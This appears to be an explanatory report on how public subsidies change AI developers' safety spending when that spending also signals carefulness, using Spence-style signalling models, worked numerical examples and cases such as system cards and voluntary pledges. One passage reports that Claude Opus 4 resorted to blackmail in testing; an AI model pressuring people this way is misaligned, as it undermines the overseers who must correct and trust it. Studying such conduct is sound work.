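# How public subsidies change AI developers' safety investment when that investment is also a signal

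## Why governments might pay for developers' safety work, and what a signal is

A safety subsidy for artificial intelligence (AI) is public support that lowers what a developer pays to make its systems less likely to cause harm, or to test whether they would. It may be cash, a tax credit or a service in kind. Safety investment is the money, staff and compute (the processing power used to train and run models) that the developer puts into that work.

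Developers already spend on safety without public help, partly because they bear some of the harm their systems do, through lost sales, fines and lawsuits. They also do it because customers, investors and governments treat a developer better when they trust it. These outsiders cannot see how careful a developer is, so they judge it by visible actions such as safety spending. Economists call a visible, costly action of this kind a signal. A government that subsidises safety work therefore makes it cheaper for developers both to reduce harm and to signal that they are careful.

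### Why a developer may spend too little

A company deciding whether to take a precaution compares its cost with the losses the company itself would suffer. It counts other people's losses only to the extent that a court, a regulator or an angry customer would make it pay for them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have the least reason to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed and hard to trace. Its example is a sexual image made with an AI system without the consent of the person shown. That person is harmed despite having bought nothing from the developer.

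The gap is wider for some accidents than for others. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from those that hurt bystanders. A customer who gets bad advice from a chatbot can switch to a competitor, so the developer has a commercial reason to prevent the harm even if nobody sues. Bystanders can't take their business elsewhere, so liability has to provide nearly all of the developer's incentive to protect them.

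However, a company held liable cannot pay more than it owns. Lawyers call an injurer "judgment-proof" when its assets are less than the damage it may do. For example, a developer with $5 billion in assets might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss to society is $100 million, but the developer stands to lose only $5 million of that. A $10 million precaution that removed the danger would therefore be worth its cost to society but not to the developer's shareholders.

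It is less clear how far this describes real developers. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asked whether a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, would bankrupt the leading firms. He found it extremely unlikely for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, but quite plausible for many of the start-ups. To his own surprise, he concluded that judgment-proofness was not the industry's main distortion. His company figures date from 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, and he expected the start-ups' fortunes to swing widely. A company may also be unable to turn a high valuation into cash to pay damages, since investors may flee after it causes a disaster. The argument from limited assets also becomes stronger as the damage rises above $20 billion.

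Trout puts more weight on the economics of safety research. Such research is mostly intangible, and intangible assets such as algorithms leak to competitors more readily than machinery does. The cost also comes early, and it is the same whether a developer serves a tenth of the market or all of it. Suppose a new safety method costs 60 to develop and would be worth 25 to each of four developers. Together they would gain 100, but none will pay 60 to gain 25 while the other three copy the result. More competitors make this worse, because each has less output over which to recover the cost.

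This argument applies to some kinds of safety work more than others. Firms have spent their own money extensively refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its training. Trout suspects a shortage in exploratory research, such as how to control a model that may be untrustworthy. His suspicion rests on good theory, not measurement. The few empirical studies he cites on a related question, whether concentrated industries invest more in pollution control, contradict one another.

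He adds a problem of shared reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators found that one plant's failure had damaged the reputation of them all. Similarly, an AI developer that cuts corners keeps the savings, while its rivals suffer part of the damage.

Competition can increase investment in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it and bear the cost of accidents. The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because each wants an edge over the others. The provider may invest too little, because its safety work helps every firm but it must bargain with each over the access fee and captures only part of what it saves them. To illustrate with Tsoy's formula, suppose the provider charges a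 flat subscription and holds half the bargaining power, the firms still do some safety training of their own, and four times the provider's data is worth only twice as much to them. The provider then chooses a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's joint profit. This calculation omits harm to bystanders, and Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, so counting harm to outsiders would make the shortfall larger.

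Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value people place on their own survival. By his figures, a person would pay $100,000, more than the average annual income, to avoid a 1% risk of death. If the danger from AI lies within the next two decades, this valuation could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it, and spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he models. The result depends on how effectively the spending reduces the risk, and it does not settle whether AI developers should receive the money.

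### Being believed

Less has been written about the second motive. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses "beneficence signaling" for all the ways developers show one another, users, regulators and the public that their technology and the way they build it benefit society. Her examples include ethics principles, scores on fairness metrics and consent to independent audits. A company does not choose which of its visible actions others treat as beneficence signals.

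A company's statements alone can't show that it is careful, because careless companies can publish the same principles just as easily. Rosenstock therefore asks how hard any proposed signal is to fake and how much it costs. She also notes that developers can send cheap signals without changing much, but may be unable to afford expensive ones in a competitive market.

The formal treatment of this problem comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), in which an employer cannot tell more productive applicants from less productive ones. The more productive type is worth 2 to the employer and the less productive type is worth 1, and each applicant knows his own type. Schooling does not make applicants more productive in this example, but the employer can see how much they have. An amount *y* of schooling costs the more productive type *y*/2 and the less productive type *y*. Applicants are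 the senders, schooling is the signal and the employer is the receiver.

Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least *y\** of schooling is worth 2 and anyone with less is worth 1, and pays accordingly. Then nobody gains from any amount of schooling other than zero or exactly *y\**. Less productive people get no schooling if 1 is more than 2 − *y\**, that is, if *y\** is above 1. More productive people get *y\** if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, that is, if *y\** is below 2. So if *y\** is between 1 and 2, the people he hires turn out to be as productive as he expected. Spence calls such beliefs self-confirming. In his equilibrium, the employer's beliefs determine wages, wages determine how much schooling people choose, and those choices confirm the beliefs.

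Schooling can be a signal of type only if it costs the two types different amounts. That difference is not enough by itself, though. If schooling were available only in amounts of one or three units, one unit would not deter the less productive type, and three would cost the more productive type more than they gained.

Two of Spence's side remarks matter for subsidising a signal. First, an informative signal can leave everyone worse off. If half the applicants are more productive and half are less productive, all earn 1.5 without signalling. Once schooling sorts them, the less productive earn 1 and the more productive keep less than 1.5 after the cost of schooling. (Spence grants that sorting has value if it puts people in the right jobs.) Second, schooling may raise productivity as well as reveal it, but if it raises productivity enough, everyone invests heavily and schooling no longer shows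 who is more productive. Safety work is productive in this sense, since it can prevent harm whether or not anyone observes it.

### Separating, pooling and the outcomes in between

The vocabulary is easier to explain with used cars. Some sellers have sound cars and some have bad ones, and only the seller knows which. A one-year guarantee costs the seller of a sound car little and the seller of a bad car a lot.

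In a separating equilibrium, only sellers of sound cars offer the guarantee, so a buyer who sees one knows the car is sound. In a pooling equilibrium, either all sellers offer it or none do, and the buyer learns nothing about a car's quality. In partial pooling, every sound car comes with a guarantee and so do some of the bad ones. Suppose half of all cars are sound and a quarter of the bad-car sellers imitate. Then 80% of the cars with a guarantee are sound, so a guarantee is good evidence of a sound car but not proof. This mixture lasts only while bad-car sellers do equally well whether or not they imitate, because otherwise either all of them would imitate or none would.

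The same market can often settle into any of several equilibria. Spence's example has infinitely many separating equilibria, one for each *y\** between 1 and 2. It also has pooling equilibria, including some in which everybody buys schooling that gives the employer no information. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (2017) traces the problem to signals that nobody sends. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives no guidance on an event that had probability zero. If no seller ever offers a five-year guarantee, buyers can believe that any seller who did would be a crook, and as long as they believe this, no seller will offer one.

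Theorists rule out some equilibria by restricting what a receiver may believe after an unexpected signal. The usual rule is the D1 refinement, which Banks and Sobel published in 1987. The receiver attributes an unexpected signal to the type with more to gain from sending it. Under the exact test in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025), one type counts as likelier to have sent the signal if it would strictly gain under every response that would leave the other type no worse off.

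D1 can be applied to Spence's example when half the applicants are of each type, nobody has any schooling and all earn 1.5. If an applicant then appears with 0.4 units of schooling, a less productive applicant would gain from this only at a wage above 1.9, while a more productive one would gain at any wage above 1.7. The employer therefore concludes that the applicant is more productive and offers 2. This gives more productive applicants a reason to get schooling, so the outcome in which nobody has any doesn't last. In standard games of this kind, D1 leaves only the separating outcome in which the better type signals just enough to deter imitation. Economists call this the Riley outcome, and in Spence's example it is *y\** = 1.

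That choice is open to dispute. When the less productive are very rare, everyone else in the Riley outcome still gets schooling to distinguish themselves, although both types would do better with almost no schooling and a wage close to 2. A rival criterion proposed by Grossman and Perry in 1986 rejects the Riley outcome in that case. D1 also does not guarantee separation once the costs change shape. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), senders may use AI to produce the signal, which changes the cost of imitation, and under some conditions D1 then selects a pooling outcome. Where those conditions fail, partial pooling may still survive. A subsidy also changes the cost of a signal, so the same question will arise for safety work.

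### Two developers

The worked examples all use two developers, one strong and one weak. The strong developer can produce evidence of safety at lower cost, and only the developer itself knows which type it is. Receivers (customers, investors or a regulator) value a developer at 10 if they believe it is strong and at 4 if they believe it is weak. Half of all developers are strong, so receivers value a developer at 7 if they know nothing about it. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

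For beliefs in between, the value is 4 + 6*p*, where *p* is the probability receivers assign to the developer being strong. If all strong developers and a share *x* of the weak ones show the same evidence, a developer with that evidence is valued at 4 + 6/(1 + *x*). This is 10 when no weak developers imitate the strong ones, 8.8 when a quarter do and 7 when all do. A weak developer can gain at most 6 by passing for strong.

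### Forms of support and how to count their value

Governments can help with safety work in several ways:

- A per-unit subsidy pays every developer the same fixed sum for each unit of work, such as a day of testing.
- A proportional subsidy refunds a fixed share of what the developer spent, as a tax credit does.
- An earmarked subsidy is support that the developer may use only for safety work. The condition can attach to compute as well as to cash.
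- Free compute gives the developer processing power at public expense. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) deals with support of this type, which without an earmark may go into making models more capable.
- Free testing means that the state runs the tests or pays someone else to.

Proportional subsidies, unlike per-unit ones, pay more per unit to developers with higher costs. If a day of testing costs the strong developer 100 and the weak one 200, a per-unit subsidy of 20 gives each of them 20 a day, while a proportional subsidy of 20% gives the strong developer 20 and the weak one 40.

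Judging any of these requires a measure of total welfare, which is the benefits to everyone minus the real resources used and the cost of public funds. Payments from one party to another cancel out. The cost of public funds is what the economy loses, beyond the tax itself, when the state raises a unit of tax, because taxes discourage some worthwhile work and trade. The worked examples use an assumed value of 0.3, which a reader with a better figure for a particular country can replace.

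Suppose a developer does safety work that costs 3 and spares outsiders 5 of harm, and the state covers 2 of the cost. The subsidy moves 2 from taxpayers to the developer, so the transfer itself doesn't change total welfare. If raising the 2 in taxes causes a loss of 0.6, the net benefit is 5 − 3 − 0.6 = 1.4. Changes in reputation also mostly cancel, because one developer valued at 10 and another at 4 are together worth the same as two valued at 7. Better information therefore adds to welfare only when a receiver uses it to make a better decision, such as keeping a dangerous product out of a hospital.

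*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) instead adds up participants' profits and consumers' gains before deducting the subsidy's cost. By that method, the 2 in the example would count as profit for the developer but not as a loss to anyone, and the subsidy would look better by 2.6 than it does here.

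## Establish what the developer is signalling, and to whom

A subsidy changes what outsiders learn about a developer only if the work it pays for is a signal. The work is a signal if outsiders can see it, they treat the developer better because of it, and it costs a safer developer less than a less safe one. Work that fails any of these tests may still prevent harm and deserve public money, but it won't show outsiders which developers are safer.

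### Three tests for a signal

A developer cannot easily show outsiders that it is safe. *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, lists what outsiders would have to be confident of before they could regard a developer as no significant danger to third parties. They would have to be confident that it will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one or let thieves take its models. They would also need confidence that its statements about risks, safeguards and uses are complete and accurate, that it has no plans to harm anyone, and that any change of plan would be visible early enough for others to act.

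Outsiders can check little of this, and the evidence that would convince them may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors confirm particular claims without sharing the evidence, and that whistleblowers be rewarded for exposing false ones. He also favours legal disclosure requirements, so that no company takes the commercial risk of disclosing alone. Before the November 2024 US election, he judged that all the industry's pre-release testing had fallen far short of his standard.

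Companies also choose which results to publish. Rosenstock notes that a company can advertise a good score on one metric and leave out a bad score on a related one without saying anything untrue. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence if the developer was free to hide a failure.

The second test is whether receivers reward openness, and sometimes they punish it. After Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in testing, Fortune (2025) suggested that such disclosures might make other companies less forthcoming. OpenAI had recently released GPT-4.1 without a system card (a report on a model's risks and test results), saying that the model was not at the frontier. Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Neither case proves that fear of a backlash was the reason. But a finding that a regulator welcomes may well put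 customers off, so the analyst has to identify the receiver before asking whether openness is rewarded.

Suppose an outside audit costs the strong developer 3 and the weak one 7, because the weak one has more faults to repair before it can pass. As before, passing for strong raises a developer's value by 6, from 4 to 10. That gain exceeds the strong developer's cost but not the weak one's, so only the strong developer buys the audit. Receivers who see an audit can therefore conclude that the developer is strong.

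Now suppose the audit costs 3 for a rich developer and 7 for a poor one, because the poor developer must put off other work to pay for it. Half the developers in each group are strong. If all the rich developers bought the audit, half the buyers would be weak, so receivers would value an audited developer at 7, the same as an unaudited one, and nobody would gain by paying. An investor worried about bankruptcy might still reward the audit, but only because it showed that the developer was rich.

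Wealth and safety may be somewhat correlated. If 70% of rich developers and 30% of poor ones were strong, an audit that only the rich bought would raise a developer's value from 5.8 to 8.2. That gain of 2.4 is still less than the audit's price, and receivers could have learned as much from the developer's accounts.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports experiments on hiring and start-up investing in which applicants' access to ChatGPT lowered evaluators' accuracy by 4–9%. Accuracy improved, however, for applicants from non-English-speaking countries, plausibly because polished English had been harder for them to produce for reasons unrelated to their ability. A subsidy might similarly make a safety signal clearer if it removed differences in developers' wealth but not in their competence.

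A signal that passes all three tests can stop working once people know it earns a reward. Rosenstock's example is a colonial bounty on dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed cobras. A safety signal can fail in the same way wherever a developer can produce the indicator without the safety.

### Four ways to make a signal costly

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They sort costly signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost. The last column translates their categories to the developer's case.

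| Type of cost | When the sender pays | A state's version | A developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A promise to which voters and allies can hold it | A public pledge to pause, or a contract with penalties |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | Paying for outside tests before a release |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | Paying outside evaluators every year |
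| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover some of the cost later | Bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes | A deposit that it gets back after clean audits |

Patell and Guest think sunk and installment costs are poorly suited to their problem. An aggressive state and a restrained one both want to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive one has more to gain because it plans to dominate its rivals later. It will therefore take on any sunk or installment cost that the restrained state would.

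A signal that costs every developer the same doesn't show which ones intend to cut corners. Suppose that trust is worth 6 to any developer, and that a careless one could save another 2 by cutting corners after winning it. The careful developer will pay up to 6 for the signal and the careless one up to 8, so outsiders can't tell from the payment which is which. A penalty for breaking a promise to be careful can change what the careless developer does. With a fine of 5 and a 50% chance of detection, breaking the promise costs 2.5 on average and saves only 2, so the careless developer keeps it. Outsiders still can't tell the two apart, but both now behave carefully.

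The comparison with states is imperfect, partly because Patell and Guest's states differ in what they want, whereas the strong and weak developers differ in what it costs them to produce evidence. Sunk costs can therefore be a credible signal for developers even though they fail as one for states, because a demanding outside test is cheaper to pass with a sound model, whatever its developer intends.

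Penalties and deposits have more force for a company than for a state, because a court can enforce a company's contracts but cannot make the United States honour a promise to China. They still cannot exceed what the company owns. Installment costs may be weaker for developers, because a company that pays evaluators from year to year can stop, which makes its commitment only a pledge to keep paying. Money placed in a separate fund at the start would be harder to withdraw.

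Two problems that Patell and Guest describe for states also apply to companies. The "power shift" problem is that a penalty large enough to deter a country today may look trivial once AI has made that country far more powerful. A fixed fine likewise deters a developer less as the developer grows. The "type shift" problem is that intentions change, partly because the people in charge change. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 2026) listed four recent departures from OpenAI, including its head of ethics and its head of safety systems. Such departures make a company's earlier signals a less reliable guide to its intentions, though they don't prove that those intentions have changed.

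### What GPT-4's system card and Claude's delay signalled

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, had already applied these four categories to AI. Its case study of private companies compares OpenAI's publication of a system card with Anthropic's decision to hold back a chatbot.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, described the model's convincing falsehoods, its skill at giving illicit advice and other risks, and outlined how the company had prepared the model for release. CSET judged that researchers had received the card well but that it had been less successful as a broader signal of commitment to safety. ChatGPT had overshadowed it. OpenAI had launched the chatbot four months earlier as a modest "research preview", and its success had competitors rushing to catch up. Google,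 for example, created a fast track through its internal reviews.

CSET judged Anthropic more favourably. Anthropic had delayed its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product, and CSET credited it with avoiding "frantic corner-cutting", in a sentence quoted by The Decoder. CSET classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up future revenue that it could not recover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that the company lost its lead in the market because of the decision, NDTV reported.

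Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, sat on OpenAI's board when it was published. According to The Decoder, the criticism led to a confrontation between her and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

The delay is a less clear signal than CSET's account suggests. Outsiders could not see an unreleased model in 2022, so the decision could reassure them only after they heard about it. A developer also gives up little by waiting if its product is not ready, and customers could not easily rule that out.

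Anthropic later used both methods together. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Selected technology partners received access. Outsiders knew of this decision at once but could not easily tell how much it cost Anthropic, since restricted access may also have commercial value.

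### Scoring the promises of 2023

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, according to the text reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what the signatories had shown the public by the end of 2024.

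The research team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies, for a total of 480 decisions. Two researchers scored each decision independently, using only what the companies had published. They agreed on 75.6% of the decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models.

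Closeness to the frontier explains this ranking better than wealth alone. Apple and Nvidia, which scored 50%, have far more money than Anthropic. Frontier companies need not be more careful to score higher, because many of the commitments make most sense for companies that build advanced models, and some of the low scorers largely do not.

Scores also varied by commitment. Companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, the highest average for any commitment, but half of them made no models that generate either and mostly received the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%. Companies averaged 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

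The lowest average score was for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Wang and colleagues report this average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The company scores fit the lower figure, because eleven companies scored zero, three met two of the three indicators, and the remaining two can have met only one each.

A score of zero may mean that a company did not do the work or that it did not publish evidence of it. Only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting, and companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret. The scores are therefore a better measure of what receivers could see than of what developers did. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a step towards a commitment even where the company's other actions contradicted it. The scores also do not show what the companies would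 have done without the promises.

### A pledge dropped and a pledge matched

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic will now delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which quotes Axios.

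The original pledge was public, but it tied Anthropic's hands only loosely because Anthropic had written it alone and could change it without anyone's agreement. Keeping the pledge also became more expensive as the company grew. NineTwoThree, a technology vendor, estimates that Anthropic was worth roughly $4 billion when it made the pledge. A pause then would have put far less revenue at risk than a pause in 2026.

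A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones may build the most powerful systems. But the new promise is a much weaker signal than the old one. It lapses when the race is close, which is when a pause would hurt the developer most, so a less careful company could make the same promise while giving up little. Receivers also have reason to discount other voluntary pledges, because they have seen a company known for caution withdraw its original promise.

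The second event was an essay Amodei published on 12 September 2026, which called on the industry to pace its progress. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who assess a developer's work from inside the company. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed with the aim and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

A sceptic could read this as easy imitation, since Anthropic had already committed. OpenAI would lose little ground to it by following and would have stood out by refusing. OpenAI had also shown less enthusiasm than Anthropic for binding rules. In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months, with public reports and civil penalties. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

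The other reading is that both developers were sincere. A careful company that feared moving alone would also follow as soon as a rival moved. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, before Amodei's essay, and Toner, who had by then left its board, called that pause a positive sign. The Massachusetts bill slightly favours the sceptical reading, but a company can dislike penalties and still welcome evaluators. Its attitude may also have changed over the summer.

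The terms of access matter more than the announcement. Suppose hosting embedded evaluators costs a strong developer 1. If the evaluators can see everything and publish what they find, hosting them might cost a weak developer 7, so it would not match a pledge that brings it at most 6. If the terms cost a weak developer 5, a fifth of weak developers would match, and receivers would value a developer with evaluators at 9. If developers could choose friendly evaluators and veto their reports, the cost to a weak developer might fall to 2. Every weak developer would then match, so receivers would learn nothing from the pledge and would again value developers at 7. The evaluators might still find faults that the developer then repaired.

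### Whether customers or investors pay for safety

Direct evidence that customers or investors reward safety is scarce, and much of it comes from interested parties. NineTwoThree says that Anthropic's old pledge gave business customers something concrete to point to when they compared suppliers, but offers no figures for sales won that way. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says that Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Her criticism implies that the company expected safety to sell, but doesn't show that customers paid more for it.

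Some of the evidence points the other way. Amodei himself says Anthropic lost its market lead by holding Claude back, so whatever trust it gained did not make up for the delay. All 16 companies scored on the White House commitments reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models. A developer that wants the regulator's trust may value such an agreement even if customers ignore it.

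The change to Anthropic's pledge offers a way to test how much customers and investors valued it. If business customers valued the pledge, those with the most to lose from an unsafe model should have become less willing to renew or demanded lower prices after February 2026. A researcher would have to compare them with similar customers of other developers, because new models and prices arrived during the same months. If investors valued the pledge, Anthropic should have had to offer them better terms to raise money.

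## Work out what a subsidy on safety spending does

A literature search in October 2026 found no published model that puts a subsidy into a safety-signalling game among AI developers. In 2023, Rosenstock had named game-theoretic policy analysis as the field that would most obviously benefit from considering signalling. Several models do include subsidies, including the one in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, in which a government chooses between developers that differ in productivity or concern for safety.

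Tsoy's model of a provider and the firms that build on its language model comes closest. Everyone in it knows everyone else's safety costs, so nobody has anything to signal. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits at the taxpayer's expense, but the effect depends on who receives them. As long as the firms do some safety training of their own, they cut it by as much as the provider adds, so a modest subsidy to the provider leaves the total amount of safety training unchanged. Halving the firms' cost of safety training would raise the total by about 41%, if the cost of accidents is inversely proportional to the amount of safety data.

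The rest of this analysis applies Spence's job-market model, by analogy, to the strong and weak developers introduced earlier. The numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of how large its effects would be in practice.

### A fixed payment for each unit

Suppose a unit of visible safety work costs the strong developer 1 and the weak developer 2. Receivers see how many units a developer has done but not what it paid for them. Passing for strong is still worth 6 (a value of 10 instead of 4). Each unit also prevents harm worth *b* to outsiders. For simplicity, assume that neither developer would do any of this work without the effect on its reputation and, for now, that a developer can do as much as it likes.

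Without a subsidy, three units of safety would cost a weak developer 6, as much as it would gain by imitating a strong one. So the strong developer invests in three units at a cost of 3, the weak developer invests in none, and receivers can tell them apart. This is the Riley outcome, which the D1 refinement selects.

Now suppose the government pays either developer *s* for each unit. A unit then costs the weak developer 2 − *s*, so the strong developer has to do 6/(2 − *s*) units to make imitation cost 6 again. With a subsidy of 0.5, that is four units. The strong developer now pays only 0.5 a unit, so its own spending falls from 3 to 2, but the real cost of the work rises from 3 to 4.

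The subsidy increases safety work because it makes imitation cheaper for weak developers. The strong developer would rather stop at three units and keep the money, but three units would now cost a weak developer only 4.5, so weak developers would start to copy it. The strong developer does a fourth unit to prevent this. The government's offer to pay weak developers therefore increases the strong developer's safety work, even though the weak developers do no work and collect nothing.

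Receivers could already tell the two developers apart, so the subsidy gives them no new information, and only the fourth unit can justify it. That unit costs 1 to produce. The government pays 0.5 on each of the four units, or 2 in total, and raising 2 in taxes costs the economy another 0.6. Welfare therefore rises only if *b* is more than 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6. Half of the government's 2 is displacement, since it replaces money the strong developer used to spend itself.

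A smaller subsidy does not lower this threshold. A payment of 0.2 produces 1/3 of a unit more work and costs the government 2/3, so an extra unit still costs the government 2, which is the weak developer's cost per unit. In general, *b* must exceed the strong developer's cost plus the cost of public funds multiplied by the weak developer's cost. If a unit cost the weak developer 4, the threshold would be 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2. A fixed payment is therefore worse value when the work is a better signal, because more of the money goes to work that the strong developer would have done anyway.

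The formula works only while *s* is below 1. At 1, the work costs the strong developer nothing, and above 1 the developer profits from every unit and has no reason to stop.

In the earlier example of total welfare, work that cost 3 spared outsiders 5 of harm, so *b* is about 1.67. At that value, the subsidy of 0.5 raises welfare by only 0.07 for each strong developer. This assumes that the fourth unit comes on top of everything else the developer does. If it takes safety specialists away from useful work that receivers can't see, *b* falls by the value of that work, which could easily turn the gain into a loss.

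### A refund of part of the cost

With a proportional subsidy of 50%, a unit costs the strong developer 0.5 and the weak developer 1. The strong developer now has to do six units to deter imitation. It spends 6 and gets 3 back, so it still pays 3 itself.

Outsiders get three extra units of work, which cost 3 to produce. The government's payment of 3 costs the economy another 0.9, so welfare rises if *b* is more than 3.9/3, or 1.3.

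The threshold is lower with the refund than with the fixed payment because the refund gives more to an imitator. A fixed payment of 0.5 halves the strong developer's cost but cuts the weak developer's by only a quarter, whereas the 50% refund halves both. The strong developer must then spend everything it saves on more work to stay ahead, so there is no displacement.

A 25% refund makes the comparison easier, because it produces the same four units as the fixed payment of 0.5.

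| Policy | Units of work (also their real cost) | Strong developer's own outlay | Government pays | Welfare rises if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 3 | 3 | 0 | – |
| Fixed payment of 0.5 a unit | 4 | 2 | 2 | *b* is above 1.6 |
| 25% refund | 4 | 3 | 1 | *b* is above 1.3 |
| 50% refund | 6 | 3 | 3 | *b* is above 1.3 |

With a refund, the government gets the fourth unit for half as much money as with a fixed payment. But the strong developer gains 1 from the fixed payment and nothing from the refund, so if strong developers say they prefer a fixed payment, that isn't evidence that it would produce more safety work.

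Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, prove a more general result that explains why the refund leaves the strong developer's outlay unchanged. In their model, the cost of a signal is its difficulty multiplied by a factor that is lower for better types. They find that in the separating equilibrium, difficulty has no effect on the share of the benefit of being recognised that a sender spends on signalling. If the cost of each unit falls by the same proportion for everyone, senders signal more until they spend as much as before. In their example, making a university admissions test easier or harder for every student need not change the total resources students use on it.

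Frankel and Kartik discuss difficulty, not subsidies, but a refund at a single rate changes everybody's costs in the same way. They also use a continuous range of types, while the worked example has two. For a standard class of cases, they find that senders spend a share β/(β + σ) of what they gain. β measures how steeply the reward rises with the type that receivers perceive, and σ measures how quickly the cost of signalling falls as the sender's true type improves. If both equal 1, senders spend half of what they gain, as the strong developer does when it spends 3 to gain 6.

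The share falls when the better types have a larger cost advantage. The fixed payment increases that advantage by changing the ratio of the two developers' costs from 1:2 to 1:3, so the strong developer spends 2 out of 6, or a third. But Frankel and Kartik count only what senders spend themselves. If we also count the taxpayers' 2, the fixed payment raises the resources that go into the signal.

This result holds only if a developer's type multiplies its whole cost, which may not be true of real safety work. The weak developer's extra cost may come from a delayed release or from sales lost after a bad test result, and it can't claim either as an expense. Suppose each unit of safety work costs both developers 1 in invoices and costs the weak one another 1 in lost sales. A 50% refund then gives each developer 0.5 per unit, just as a fixed payment would, and the threshold goes back up to 1.6.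 A government counting on the lower threshold should therefore check that the weak developer could claim its extra costs.

### Taxing the signal when the work does little good

Some visible work, such as a long report that repeats published tests, may impress receivers without making anyone much safer. If *b* is close to zero, the strong developer spends 3 to distinguish itself and outsiders gain almost nothing. A tax on the work can then raise welfare.

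With a tax of 1 per unit, a unit costs the strong developer 2 and the weak developer 3. Two units are now enough to deter imitation, so receivers can still tell the developers apart, and the real cost of the signal falls from 3 to 2. The government collects 2 from each strong developer. If it uses this revenue to reduce other taxes, the economy saves a further 0.6, so the tax raises welfare as long as *b* is below 1.6. If the revenue doesn't replace other taxes, *b* has to be below 1.

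When *b* is between 1.3 and 1.6, both this tax and a proportional subsidy are better than doing nothing. The tax discourages work that is worth more than it costs, but this loss is outweighed by the benefit of raising money that the government would otherwise have to raise in a more damaging way. This argument carries little weight for a government that has enough other ways to raise revenue without much damage.

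Economists have studied the efficiency of signalling since at least 1974, when Spence followed his job-market article with *Competitive and optimal responses to signals*, an analysis of efficiency and distribution. But according to *Optimal Redistribution and Education Signaling* (Bastani, Blumkin and Micheletto, 2025), research on optimal taxation has largely overlooked the fact that employers, and not only governments, lack information about workers.

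In *AI and the Market for Signals*, Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) study a tax on an input people use to produce a signal. In their model, workers can buy AI tokens (units of AI output) and pass the result off as their own work, and employers can't tell the difference. In education, where the submitted work has no value to anyone else, a small tax on tokens raises welfare if tokens are so cheap that nobody makes any effort. It saves the resources spent producing worthless text, and nobody learns less. In most other cases the effect is ambiguous, because the tax may eliminate valuable output or push people who already work too hard to work even harder.

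They also consider a tax on the wages that the signal earns. This reduces how much every worker needs to signal, and a small wage tax raises welfare in education. For the two developers, a one-third tax on the 6 that a strong reputation adds would have the same effect as the tax of 1 per unit. The strong developer would do two units and pay 2 in tax. But a tax on reputation would be hard to collect, because the government would have to work out how much of a company's revenue came from its reputation for safety.

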